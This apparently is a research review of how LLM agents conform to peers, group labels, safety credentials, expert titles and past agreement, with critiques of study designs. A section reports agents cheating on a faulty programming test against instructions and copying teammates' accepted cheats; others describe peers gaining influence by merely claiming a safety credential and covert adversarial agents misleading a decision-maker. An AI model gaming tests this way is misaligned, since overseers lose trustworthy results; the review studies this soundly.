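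An agent that ignored the outsider should follow the six agreeing insiders about as often as it follows seven, so ignoring the outsider can't explain the rise in conformity. The agent may be reacting against whatever the outsider answers, or the mixed labels may make its own group stand out. An experimenter could test these two explanations by having the outsider give the same wrong answer as the insiders. Conformity should then fall if agents react against outsiders, and rise if the contrast between labels is responsible.

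The same pattern appeared when the outsider was a person. Agents followed a wrong AI majority 17.4% of the time without an ally and 20.0% when one human gave the correct answer, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

Without labels, a single ally made no difference on average (13.3% and 14.1%), whereas in Asch's experiments one ally greatly reduced conformity. Hussain and Nielbo, however, found that one correct peer reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Model size may explain part of this disagreement. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, an ally raised conformity in five models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and lowered it slightly in all four models with at least 27 billion. Hussain and Nielbo tested no model below 14 billion. Their unanimous groups also had four peers instead of seven, so one dissenter probably had more influence.

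### Reasoning before answering

In the trials so far, agents had to reply with only a letter. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason first, conformity fell to 6.7% without labels, 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority. They conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects, because neither labelled rate differs significantly from the rate without labels.

However, the two labelled rates still differ by 2.4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.7). The gap is 3.2 points for colours, 3.3 for model families and 0.8 for AI and humans, and only the last could easily be chance. Reasoning therefore removed about three-quarters of the average gap. It also stopped the correct outsider from increasing conformity, since agents followed an in-group majority 8.1% of the time without an ally and 8.0% with an outsider as ally.

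Reasoning can help agents resist a wrong majority, but it can also make them resist useful corrections. Qu and colleagues found that when models were asked to think step by step, the share of correct answers they abandoned to agree with a unanimous wrong group fell from 63.9% to 36.5%. The models also became less likely to replace a wrong answer with a correct one.

Hussain and Nielbo found one exception in MMLU subjects where models can reliably work out the answer. There, reasoning made models keep more correct answers (by 7.2 points) and also accept more corrections (by 9.6 points). On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning improved one of these only at the expense of the other. Reasoning seems to help most when it gives the agent good evidence of its own to compare with its peers' answers.

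### Safety credentials

Soffer and colleagues then replaced the groups with safety credentials. One version described systems as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned", and the other described them as "safety-audited" or "unaudited". The agent was told it had the credential, told it lacked it, or told nothing about its own status. The table averages the two versions.

| Agent's own status | Credentialed majority | Uncredentialed majority |
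|---|---|---|
| Credentialed | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Uncredentialed | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Across the first and last rows, both groups appear in both roles, so we can separate the effect of the credential from that of sharing a group. Agents followed credentialed majorities in 21.2% of trials on average and uncredentialed ones in 7.4%, a difference of 13.9 points before rounding. They followed majorities that shared their status in 17.7% of trials and majorities that did not in 10.9%, a difference of 6.8 points. The credential had about twice the effect of sharing a group, but the in-group effect remained after averaging over credentialed and uncredentialed majorities.

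The highest rate in the study, 35.8%, occurred when credentialed agents faced a credentialed majority that was wrong and one peer without the credential who was right. Nothing in the prompt verified the credentials, so a peer could gain this influence just by claiming to have one.

### When an insider and an outsider disagree

The majorities in these experiments are always wrong, so an agent that discounts outsiders makes fewer mistakes, but in a real team the outsiders are sometimes right. *Truth or Tribe* reports an experiment in which the outsider is sometimes wrong and sometimes right. An agent answers alone, then sees an insider and an outsider give different answers.

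Each agent has a persona, a short description of the person it plays. The experimenters asked a model to write six variants of each persona, ranging from "completely unrelated" (similarity 0) to "almost same" (similarity 1). The three most similar variants served as insiders and the other three as outsiders. The distance between an insider and an outsider is the insider's similarity minus the outsider's, and ranges from 0.2 to 1.

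In the first test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o adopted the insider's answer more often than the outsider's. The gap was 4.3 points at a distance of 0.2 and 20.8 points at a distance of 1. The next table shows how often agents answered the same questions correctly at a distance of 1.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only outsider right | Only insider right |
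|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

All three models did a lot better with a correct insider. A correct outsider helped Qwen but hardly helped GPT-4o or DeepSeek. At a distance of 0.2, however, GPT-4o did almost as well with a correct outsider (71.9%) as with a correct insider (72.9%).

In another test, the agent saw a wrong answer from one peer, who was an insider in some trials and an outsider in others. The agent adopted the insider's answer more often in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 2 to 12 percentage points. These adoption rates aren't conformity rates in the sense used by Soffer and colleagues, because they must include many questions that the agent would have got wrong anyway. *Truth or Tribe* describes its analysis as limited to questions the agent had answered correctly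 alone, but on HLE, GPT-4o adopted an insider's wrong answer 70.3% of the time while its error rate rose by only 13.0 points. If every trial had begun with a correct answer, the error rate would have risen by at least 70.3 points.

When the experimenters hid the peers' personas, the preference for insiders nearly disappeared. The design almost guarantees this result, because the agent then cannot tell the two peers apart and their order is random. The test confirms that nothing else in the prompt favors the insider, but it does not show which part of a persona the agent responds to.

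Expertise may explain why some agents follow insiders. In the published example, the agent is a software engineer, the insider is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the outsider is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. The agent could reasonably follow the data scientist on a technical question because the data scientist seems more competent. The personas come from many occupations, so this confound won't always favour the insider, but averages over all agents can't show how often it does. Agents with an artist's persona would provide a good test, because they would follow the artist if they preferred similar peers and the data scientist if they preferred expertise.

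*Truth or Tribe* also reports that the preference for insiders was stronger in MMLU subjects where the agent was less accurate alone (r = −0.70), and interprets this as agents relying on identity when a question is hard. The same correlation could arise if harder questions raised the rates of adopting wrong answers from insiders and outsiders by the same factor. For example, if the rates rose from 10% for insiders and 8% for outsiders to 50% and 40%, the gap would grow from 2 to 10 percentage points even though the ratio stayed the same.

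### Shared gender and race

In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) used personas that don't mention expertise. They gave each agent one of five gender identities or one of four racial identities, and paired every persona with itself and with every other. In one task, two agents with different answers to a hard science question reconsidered their answers together. In the other, one agent tried to change another's position on a contested issue, such as whether police should have to wear body cameras.

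The researchers prepared the opening answers and arguments in advance and swapped them between personas, so the content did not depend on which persona presented it. The table shows how often an agent adopted its partner's position.

| Task | Model | Gender: all pairs | Gender: same persona | Race: all pairs | Race: same persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
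| Science questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.3% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Science questions | DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Contested claims | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Contested claims | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 46.0% |
| Contested claims | DeepSeek-V3 | 72.3% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |

Each persona appears in both roles, so the main effects cancel out in these averages. This matters because some personas were more persuasive than others with everyone. For example, when only the persuader had a persona, GPT-4o accepted arguments from a White persona at least 9.9 points less often than from any other racial persona.

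The same-persona rate was higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The difference averaged 1.3 points for science questions and 6.3 points for contested claims, so sharing a persona mattered more when there was no agreed answer.

The rates for contested claims depend on an unusual instruction: the agents being persuaded had to state their position without justifying it. According to the extended version, *From Single to Societal* (2025), the instruction was used because Gemini and DeepSeek otherwise almost never changed position in the first round. As with reasoning in the study by Soffer and colleagues, having to give reasons may make agents harder to influence.

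Conformity on questions of taste shows that evidence is not the only reason agents yield to a majority. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had agents vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, after telling them that others preferred the fruit they didn't. Four of the six models gave up their preference more often when the other voters would see their vote. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Being observed gives an agent no evidence about which fruit is better, but the agents may have taken the added sentence as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

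An in-group label could make an agent conform more because its peers seem better informed or because their approval matters more. An experiment that varies both the peers' group and whether the agent answers publicly or privately, as Abrams and colleagues did with people, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Similar personas or assigned labels

*Truth or Tribe* defines groups by similarity, while Soffer and colleagues assign colour labels. Similarity can vary by degrees, so an experiment can test whether the effect grows as peers become more different. But each change in similarity also changes what the agent knows about a peer's occupation, values and likely competence. A colour label gives none of that information, so the effect of colours is better evidence that group membership alone matters. However, a prompt that names a Group Blue and a Group Green may suggest that the groups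 are supposed to matter.

Personas also complicate the results. Li and colleagues told agents to mirror the knowledge and abilities of their persona, so an agent that sides with someone of the same race may be acting out how it expects people to behave. That matters for simulations of society but is weak evidence of how a coding agent treats another model. Soffer and colleagues avoided this problem in the AI and family conditions by telling each model the truth about what it was.

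An experiment would show whether persona or colour matters more if it gave some peers a persona like the agent's but the other group's colour, and gave others a very different persona but the agent's own colour.

### From answers to conduct

Peers can influence what agents do as well as what they answer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by making its program return the wrong result for that one input.

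When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

These two groups may have differed in other ways, because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would lead agents both to see more cheats and to cheat more themselves. Vaid therefore also ran an experiment with planted cheats. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 96% of Luna agents cheated, up from 44% when they saw none. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

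Without seeing any cheating, 44% of Luna agents still cheated, probably because they were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that were told this and had no teammates, 30 cheated. Of the 68 that were not told this and saw an empty team record, 4 cheated.

Much of the effect doesn't require a peer. In Vaid's experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it came from a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. The cheat gives the agent a working method, and its acceptance suggests that the method is allowed. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated.

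Warnings from an honest teammate worked much less well when the record said that an earlier cheat had been accepted. After the teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any acceptance labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, cheating depended heavily on the problem, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second one.

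Vaid did not vary the teammates' group, so we don't know whether agents copy a cheat more readily from their own model family. Adding a family name to each entry in the record would test this without changing the code. Terra would be a better actor for this test than Luna, because 96% of Luna's agents copied a single accepted cheat and a label could hardly raise that, while Terra's rate of 58% could rise or fall.

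## Deference to expert-labelled and previously reliable peers

When every peer in an experiment is wrong, following them is always a mistake. But real experts are usually right, so an agent that gives their answers extra weight may be reasoning well. An experimenter therefore needs a standard for how much weight a peer deserves before calling deference excessive.

### How much weight a peer deserves

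Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and an agent is 70% sure of A. A peer that is right 90% of the time answers B. If the peer's errors are independent of the agent's, this can happen in two ways:

- B is correct and the peer is right, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
- A is correct and the peer is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

The agent should therefore assign B a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% and switch. If the peer is right only half the time, the two products are 0.15 and 0.35, and B stays at 30%. In general, the agent should switch when the peer's accuracy exceeds its own confidence.

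The same rule is simpler in odds. If r is the peer's accuracy, then

odds of B after the advice = odds of B before × r / (1 − r)

The last factor is 9 for a peer that is right 90% of the time and 1 for a peer that is right half the time. Its natural logarithm is the weight the peer's answer should get, and these weights add up when the peers are independent.

A peer that is right half the time provides no information when there are two options, but it does when there are more. Suppose there are four options, the agent puts A at 70% and each of the others at 10%, and a wrong peer is equally likely to pick any wrong option. If the peer picks B, the agent should raise its probability for B from 10% to 25%.

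Related models share many mistakes, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between peers whose errors are independent. Suppose an agent gives answer B a 30% probability, and two peers, each right 70% of the time, both answer B. If the peers' errors are independent, the agent should raise that probability to 70%. If the second peer is an exact copy of the first, its answer adds nothing, and the probability should rise only to 50%. If the second peer repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, the probability should rise to 57%.

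A single related model that disagrees with the agent can deserve more weight than an independent peer that disagrees. Suppose a related model is right 90% of the time overall, but 96% of the time when the agent is right and 76% when the agent is wrong. If it agrees with the agent's answer, A, the probability of A should rise to 90%, compared with 95% for an equally accurate independent peer. But if it answers B, the probability of B should rise to 89%, compared with 79% for the independent peer, because the related model so rarely disagrees when the agent is right.

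### Crossing the label with correctness

Experiments on deference give an agent identical advice with and without an expert label. The key control is to make the advice right in some trials and wrong in others, which shows whether the label makes the agent follow all advice more often or helps it mainly when the advice is right.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) used this control. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgements). The prompt added a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." This sentence attributed the answer to one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other language models. The group always agreed, and its answer to each question had a 50% chance of being right.

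The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when nine sources endorsed it. The last column shows how often they were wrong with no advice, as a range across the four models.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The first two columns, which Bajaj and Tiganj call harmful conformity, include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. On BoolQ, the other models' influence was only about 5 points and the experts' about 25. The sources can still be compared, because the models' own errors should affect both columns about equally. Friends' influence was within 2 points of other models' on every set.

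The expert label raised agreement with both right and wrong advice. Overall, it multiplied the odds of giving the group's answer by about 2.7 compared with the label "other LLMs".

The experts were right half the time, so their advice was useless on average, but the prompt did not include this information. Without it, following the experts is the right choice on the assumption that experts know their subject, so these results do not show that the models deferred to experts too much.

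The published data allow a rough comparison with the standard for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its probabilities for "YES" and "NO" show how far advice moved its log-odds, which is the weight it gave the source. When nine experts were wrong about a BoolQ question, they moved the log-odds by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine other models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the members of each group are independent, these weights are right for experts who are each correct 71% of the time, other models who are correct 60% of the time, and friends who are correct 56% of the time. An accuracy of 71% is a modest assumption about experts, but the independence assumption is generous, and a model's token probabilities may not be well-calibrated beliefs.

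### When an expert and another model disagree

In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj showed the model under test opposite answers from a person and another language model. When the person was labelled an expert, 91% of the model's changes from the answer it had given alone went towards the person's answer on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the person was labelled a friend, most changes went towards the other model's answer.

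These percentages overstate the expert's influence, because models rarely changed their answers. Each question appeared twice, once with the person right and once with the person wrong, so the person contradicted the model's original answer in half of the trials. In those trials, the expert changed the answer 13% of the time on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 21% on ETHICS. A friend changed it 3% to 5% of the time.

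The friend results also show that models don't prefer advice just because it comes from a human. The experiment had no "expert LLM" source, the condition that would matter most for teams of agents, so it is unclear whether an agent labelled as an expert would have the same influence as a human expert.

### Counting harm and benefit separately

Qu and colleagues measured how often peers make a model abandon a right answer (harmful revision) and how often they correct a wrong one (beneficial revision). The two rates do not translate directly into accuracy, because they apply to different numbers of questions:

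change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × beneficial rate) − (share initially right × harmful rate)

An agent that starts with 70% of its answers right, loses 30% of those and corrects half of its errors ends up 6 percentage points less accurate. It corrects errors at a higher rate than it loses right answers, but it starts with more right answers than errors.

In the experiment, a model answered alone and then saw the answers of six people. In the mixed condition, three people gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the correct answer or all six gave the same wrong one.

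| Model | Harmful: mixed → all wrong | Beneficial: mixed → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, because harmful revision rose by 47.3 points and beneficial revision by 18.8. But both increases are measured from the mixed condition, which already favours the correct answer. Moving from mixed to "all correct" adds three votes for the correct answer, while moving to "all wrong" removes its three votes and gives all six to one wrong answer. The second change is larger, so it should have a larger effect.

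Comparing the final rates avoids this problem and leaves a gap of 11 points (62.9% and 51.5%). Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, but slightly more often when they were right. For the other three models, some of the gap may come from unstable answers, because any change from a right answer is harmful, while a change from a wrong answer is beneficial only if the new answer is correct. The questions that were initially answered wrong were probably also harder.

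Even giving up right and wrong answers at equal rates would be a poor result, because an agent whose confidence matches its accuracy should be surer of its right answers and give them up less often.

When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, errors also became more alike. Of the answers that were already wrong, 56.8% changed to the group's wrong answer, compared with 20.7% when peers were mixed. Conversation can therefore correlate errors that were initially independent, so an agent that reads these answers later will see agreement that adds very little evidence.

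### How much a title adds

Qu and colleagues also gave one of the six peers a title, such as "team leader" or "research director". With mixed peers, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. With unanimous peers, it raised harmful revision by 2.1 percentage points and beneficial revision by 2.5. The title had a much smaller effect than agreement among all six peers.

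In another test, one to five of the six people had titles and gave one answer, while the rest gave the opposite answer. As the number of people with titles rose from one to five, models switched to the titled people's answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that titles sway models whether or not the answer is correct.

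However, each additional title also added a vote for the titled answer and removed one from the other side. A model that ignored titles and followed the majority would show the same rise. Two other conditions allow a fair comparison, because in both of them five people are wrong and one is right. Only the person who is right has a title in the first condition, and only the five who are wrong have titles in the second, so any difference in how often the model chooses the wrong answer is due to the titles. The three-against-three condition is also useful, because the titles are the only systematic difference between the sides.

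### Do others yield, or does the expert hold firm?

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) argues that an expert wins arguments because it holds its position, rather than because others give way. In the experiment, two agents took 12 turns in total to discuss which of two texts was better. The first agent had the role "General Public". The second had either the same role or one of nine others, such as judge, mentor or expert. The task had no definite correct answer, so the agents could not agree by both finding it.

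The researchers recorded the second agent's verdict after its first turn and measured how often the first agent's verdict matched it at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. At turn 1 the first agent has not yet heard from the second, so a later rise in agreement means the first agent has moved towards the second agent's initial verdict.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues took conversations between two "General Public" agents and changed only the second agent's role name, to keep what the agents said the same. The table shows agreement at turns 1 and 4 for two sets of texts.

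| Model | Texts | Second agent is "General Public" | Second agent is "Expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | FairEval | 91.3% → 98.8% | 65.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | Topical-Chat | 71.7% → 75.0% | 56.7% → 51.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | FairEval | 93.8% → 98.8% | 85.0% → 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Topical-Chat | 86.7% → 91.7% | 86.7% → 95.0% |

Agreement at turn 1 was lower when the second agent was labelled an expert, which suggests that an agent with this title is less likely to adopt the view it has just heard. With GPT-4o, the difference is 26 points on one dataset and 15 on the other. With DeepSeek, it is 9 points on FairEval and zero on Topical-Chat, so the effect is not general.

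GPT-4o's agreement may also have been lower because the expert title made it more cautious rather than more stubborn. In uncontrolled conversations, GPT-4o agents in the expert role scored both texts equally 24% of the time on FairEval and 35% on Topical-Chat. A tie counts as a disagreement unless the other agent also scores a tie.

The researchers used only the expert's verdict at turn 2, so they did not measure whether the expert kept it. Showing that experts hold firm would require recording their verdicts at later turns too. *From Single to Societal* measures how others receive an agent's opinion separately from how insistent the agent is.

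The evidence that other agents defer to one labelled an expert is also weak. DeepSeek's Topical-Chat results offer the fairest comparison, since the versions with and without the label each began with 8 disagreements in 60 conversations. By turn 4, three disagreements remained with the expert and five with the ordinary agent, a difference of only two conversations.

It is also unclear which titles matter most. Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that titles suggesting expertise or personal respect have more influence than formal positions such as judge. But with GPT-4o, the word "expert" raised agreement by 5 points on FairEval and lowered it by 5 points on Topical-Chat in the controlled version.

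The remedy depends on whether an expert label makes other agents yield or makes the labelled agent hold firm. A developer can address the first effect by hiding the label from the other agents, but the second requires removing it from the labelled agent's own instructions. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the label only to the other agents, only to the labelled agent, to both or to neither.

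### When the level of authority made no difference

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports no clear effect of authority. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. Sixteen were told in their prompts that they privately opposed the policy, and four that they supported it. The policy's backing ranged from level 1, where a few people had mentioned it casually, to level 5, where the highest authority had ordered it.

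YS counted how many of the private opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. Averaged over eight models, the rate was between 80% and 88% at every authority level, and it was highest at level 1, the weakest. The differences between levels were significant when all runs were pooled (p = 0.005), but they did not follow the order of authority and were not significant in six of the eight models.

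The design could hide an effect of authority because each level had its own 20 scenarios, so topic varied along with authority. Topic had a strong effect, with conformity ranging from 78% in political scenarios to 96% in those about social relationships. YS balanced the ten broad domains across levels, but two scenarios in the same domain can still differ greatly. Using the same policies at every level and changing only the endorser would remove this problem.

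The levels may also have been more alike than their names suggest. YS instructed the model that wrote most of the scenarios to attach social penalties to dissent at every level. Agents that opposed the policy also read that others seemed to support it, and that their own goal was to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Because of these instructions, authority may have had little additional effect.

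Removing both instructions left conformity at 52% to 92%, depending on the model. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the conversation itself. But the prompt still described the policy's backing, so every condition included an endorsement. The experiment can show that the levels differ little from one another, but not that authority has no effect.

The outcome measure is also rough. A program classified statements by keywords such as "concerns" and "reasonable", and counted statements with no such words as conformity. In a check on 100 scenarios with GPT-4o mini, its classifications matched human judgements 82% of the time and showed less conformity (57.8% compared with 70.1%).

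### Why the experiments disagree

The labels in these experiments convey different information. "Domain expert" implies that a source is likely to be right about the question, "team leader" mainly conveys rank, and an order from a chief executive conveys power over the outcome. Under the standard for weighing advice, only likely accuracy should change an agent's belief about a fact. An agent that uses labels sensibly could therefore show both the large effect of experts and the small effect of titles.

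The experiments also differ in how much evidence the agents had besides the label, and a label should matter less when there is other evidence. Bajaj and Tiganj's models saw a bare answer from a single group, so they had almost nothing but the label to judge it by. Qu and colleagues' models could count six votes, and the agents in the other two studies could read arguments or a conversation.

The studies also differed in who held authority. In the experiments on factual questions, it was the source of the advice. In *Belief in Authority*, it was a participant in the debate. In YS's scenarios, it was someone who had endorsed the policy before the discussion began. Agents in YS's scenarios already had an opinion and were choosing whether to voice it, not whether to believe an expert.

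An experiment could test the first explanation directly by attributing the same factual answer to "a specialist in this subject", "the team leader" or a person without a title. If agents defer to peers they expect to be accurate, the specialist should have the most influence on questions in the subject and lose that advantage on questions outside it. If agents defer to rank itself, the team leader should have an advantage on both kinds of question.

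### Trust earned from past rounds

An agent can also learn how much to trust a peer by watching it. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a simulated quiz that varies a peer's past behaviour and current advice. The machine-learning conference ICLR published a later version in 2026 as *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*.

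The model first answers each question alone, and the researchers estimate its confidence from how widely its predictions spread over the options. They then give the model a history of four earlier rounds and the current answers of three to six peers. The history has five versions, in which peers agreed with the model in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the rounds.

Song, Pala and colleagues call this percentage trust, but it measures agreement with the model, not accuracy, so the later title's word, "rapport", describes it better. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than a record of correct answers. Suppose an agent that is right 70% of the time answers four two-option questions alongside a peer whose accuracy is either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. If the agent can verify that the peer got all four right, it should be 91% sure that the peer is the more accurate kind. If it knows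 only that the peer agreed with its own answers all four times, it should be only 75% sure, even if their errors are independent. A copy of the agent would agree every time regardless of accuracy, so a perfect record of agreement may only show that the peer is a similar model.

In the current round, a peer can support the model's original answer or oppose it in one of two ways. An "oppose-hard" peer always gives a plausible wrong answer. An "oppose-easy" peer gives the least plausible wrong answer if the model was right, and the correct answer if the model was wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B.

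| Model's original answer | Peers' current advice | Outcome | 0% past agreement | 100% past agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same right answer | Keeps right answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right | Plausible wrong answer | Keeps right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | Implausible wrong answer | Keeps right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | Correct answer | Corrects its error | 67.1% | 72.5% |
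| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Corrects its error | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Past agreement made the model follow its peers more in every row. It abandoned 22 more of every 100 right answers when peers gave implausible wrong advice, but fixed only 5 more of every 100 errors when they gave correct advice. Even when peers had always disagreed with it, their correct advice led the model to fix two-thirds of its errors.

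As in the experiment with expert labels, a peer's earlier behaviour did not predict its current advice. A peer chooses among the three kinds of advice with equal probability, and exactly one of them is correct whether the model was right or wrong, so peers are right a third of the time at every trust level. A model that sensibly relies more on peers with a good record gains nothing here, and a fall in its accuracy does not show that it misused the record. KAIROS would test whether models misuse the record more directly if peers with better records also gave better advice.

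The model's own confidence should matter as well. If a peer that is right 90% of the time contradicts an agent on a two-option question, the agent should give the peer's answer an 88% probability if it was 55% sure of its own, but only 32% if it was 95% sure. Song, Pala and colleagues report that confidence stayed about the same across trust levels. Testing whether uncertain models rely more on trusted peers would still require comparing the effect of trust on high-confidence and low-confidence questions.

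The two versions of KAIROS report different effects of model size. The 2025 version tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, some of them retrained. Social information reduced accuracy by 6% of its original level for the smallest models and by 12% for those with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The 2026 version concludes that larger models are more resilient, so the 2025 trend cannot be assumed to hold for today's largest models.

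### Ability and argument length without a label

A peer can also seem competent because of how it argues. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a representative agent that reads answers and reasons from five peers before making the final decision. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers varied the models behind these adversaries without telling the representative which models they were.

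More capable adversaries were more misleading. With three adversaries, Qwen2.5-14B misled a Qwen representative more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and GPT-4o did so more than GPT-4o mini. Ko and colleagues describe this as an effect of perceived expertise, but the representative may simply have responded to better arguments. If adversaries choose their own wrong answers, a more capable model may also choose more tempting ones. Assigning every adversary the same wrong answer would remove that advantage, and labelling identical arguments "junior" or "expert" would isolate the effect of perceived expertise.

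On several tasks, Qwen2.5-14B also misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a shared style makes an adversary more persuasive, which would be kinship bias without a label. But this comparison only varies the adversary, not the representative, so Qwen2.5-14B may just be more effective against any representative.

In another experiment, Ko and colleagues had a single adversary argue for a wrong answer in one, three or five sentences, or in one or three paragraphs. The representative's accuracy fell as the argument grew longer. They compare this to people mistaking talkativeness for competence. But a longer argument can also contain more reasons, and an agent should give more weight to additional good reasons. An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by restating the same reasons in more words.

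The adversaries were always wrong, so neither experiment shows whether capable or long-winded peers are also better at correcting mistakes. If they are, the representative may be right to listen to them in ordinary use, when peers are trying to help.

### Setting a label against a record

A label matters most when an agent knows nothing else about a peer, and it should matter less as the agent sees more of the peer's work. The calculation below shows how quickly the label's influence should fade. It assumes that the label "expert" counts as much as seeing the peer answer 9 of 10 questions correctly, and "novice" as much as seeing 5 of 10. In each row, the expert and the novice then have the same verified record. The last two columns use the earlier example of an agent that is 70% sure of A and hears B.

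| Verified record | Expected accuracy: expert | Expected accuracy: novice | Probability of B: expert | Probability of B: novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 79% | 30% |
| 5 of 10 right | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 50 of 100 right | 54% | 50% | 33% | 30% |

The expected accuracy comes from adding the answers the label stands for to the answers on record. If the expert label counts as 9 right answers out of 10, an expert who then gets 5 of 10 right has an expected accuracy of (9 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 70%. The exact figure depends on how much weight the label gets at the start, but under any reasonable choice the expert's advantage should shrink as the record grows. An agent that still gives experts a large advantage after 100 verified answers is responding to the title itself.

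To test this, an experimenter would combine each label with good and poor records of several lengths. The current advice should be right in half of the trials and have the same wording throughout. The record should include the correct answers, so that the agent can count the peer's successes instead of relying on agreement with its own answers. Chen's scripts, which set an individual's generosity against its group label, are a model for setting a peer's record against its label.

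Making advice right half the time isolates the effect of each cue, but it understates the accuracy of peers with good records. The experimenter can correct for this by weighting the results. For a peer that is right 90% of the time, results with right advice should count nine times as much as those with wrong advice. The weighted results show whether relying on the label or the record would improve the agent's accuracy in practice.

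Asking the agent for the probability of each option before and after the advice would also help, because counting switched answers misses changes in confidence. An agent that drops from 95% to 60% keeps its answer, just like one that doesn't move at all. Researchers can compare the change in log-odds directly with the change that the peer's reliability justifies. An agent may give an expert label too little weight even if it follows the label in most trials, or too much even if it rarely switches.

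## Sample size, independence and checks on the result

Model calls are cheap, so experiments on agents often use many of them. Chen made 3.3 million calls, but each comparison uses only four to eight societies per condition. Chen counted societies rather than calls because the agents in one society share a history. If one agent happens to be generous in the first round, others may copy it, and their later choices then partly reflect that chance event.

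### Effective sample size

Answers that share a society, a question or a model form a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of fully independent answers that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number in each cluster, and r is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. For 64 agents in 8 societies with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

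64 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 64 / 4.5 ≈ 14

The 64 agents are equivalent to about 14 independent agents, so the standard error is about 2.1 times as large as it would be if all 64 were independent. The effective sample size would be 64 if the correlation r were 0 and 8 if r were 1. Making the societies larger would hardly increase it. With a thousand agents in each of the eight societies and the same correlation, it would still be just under 16.

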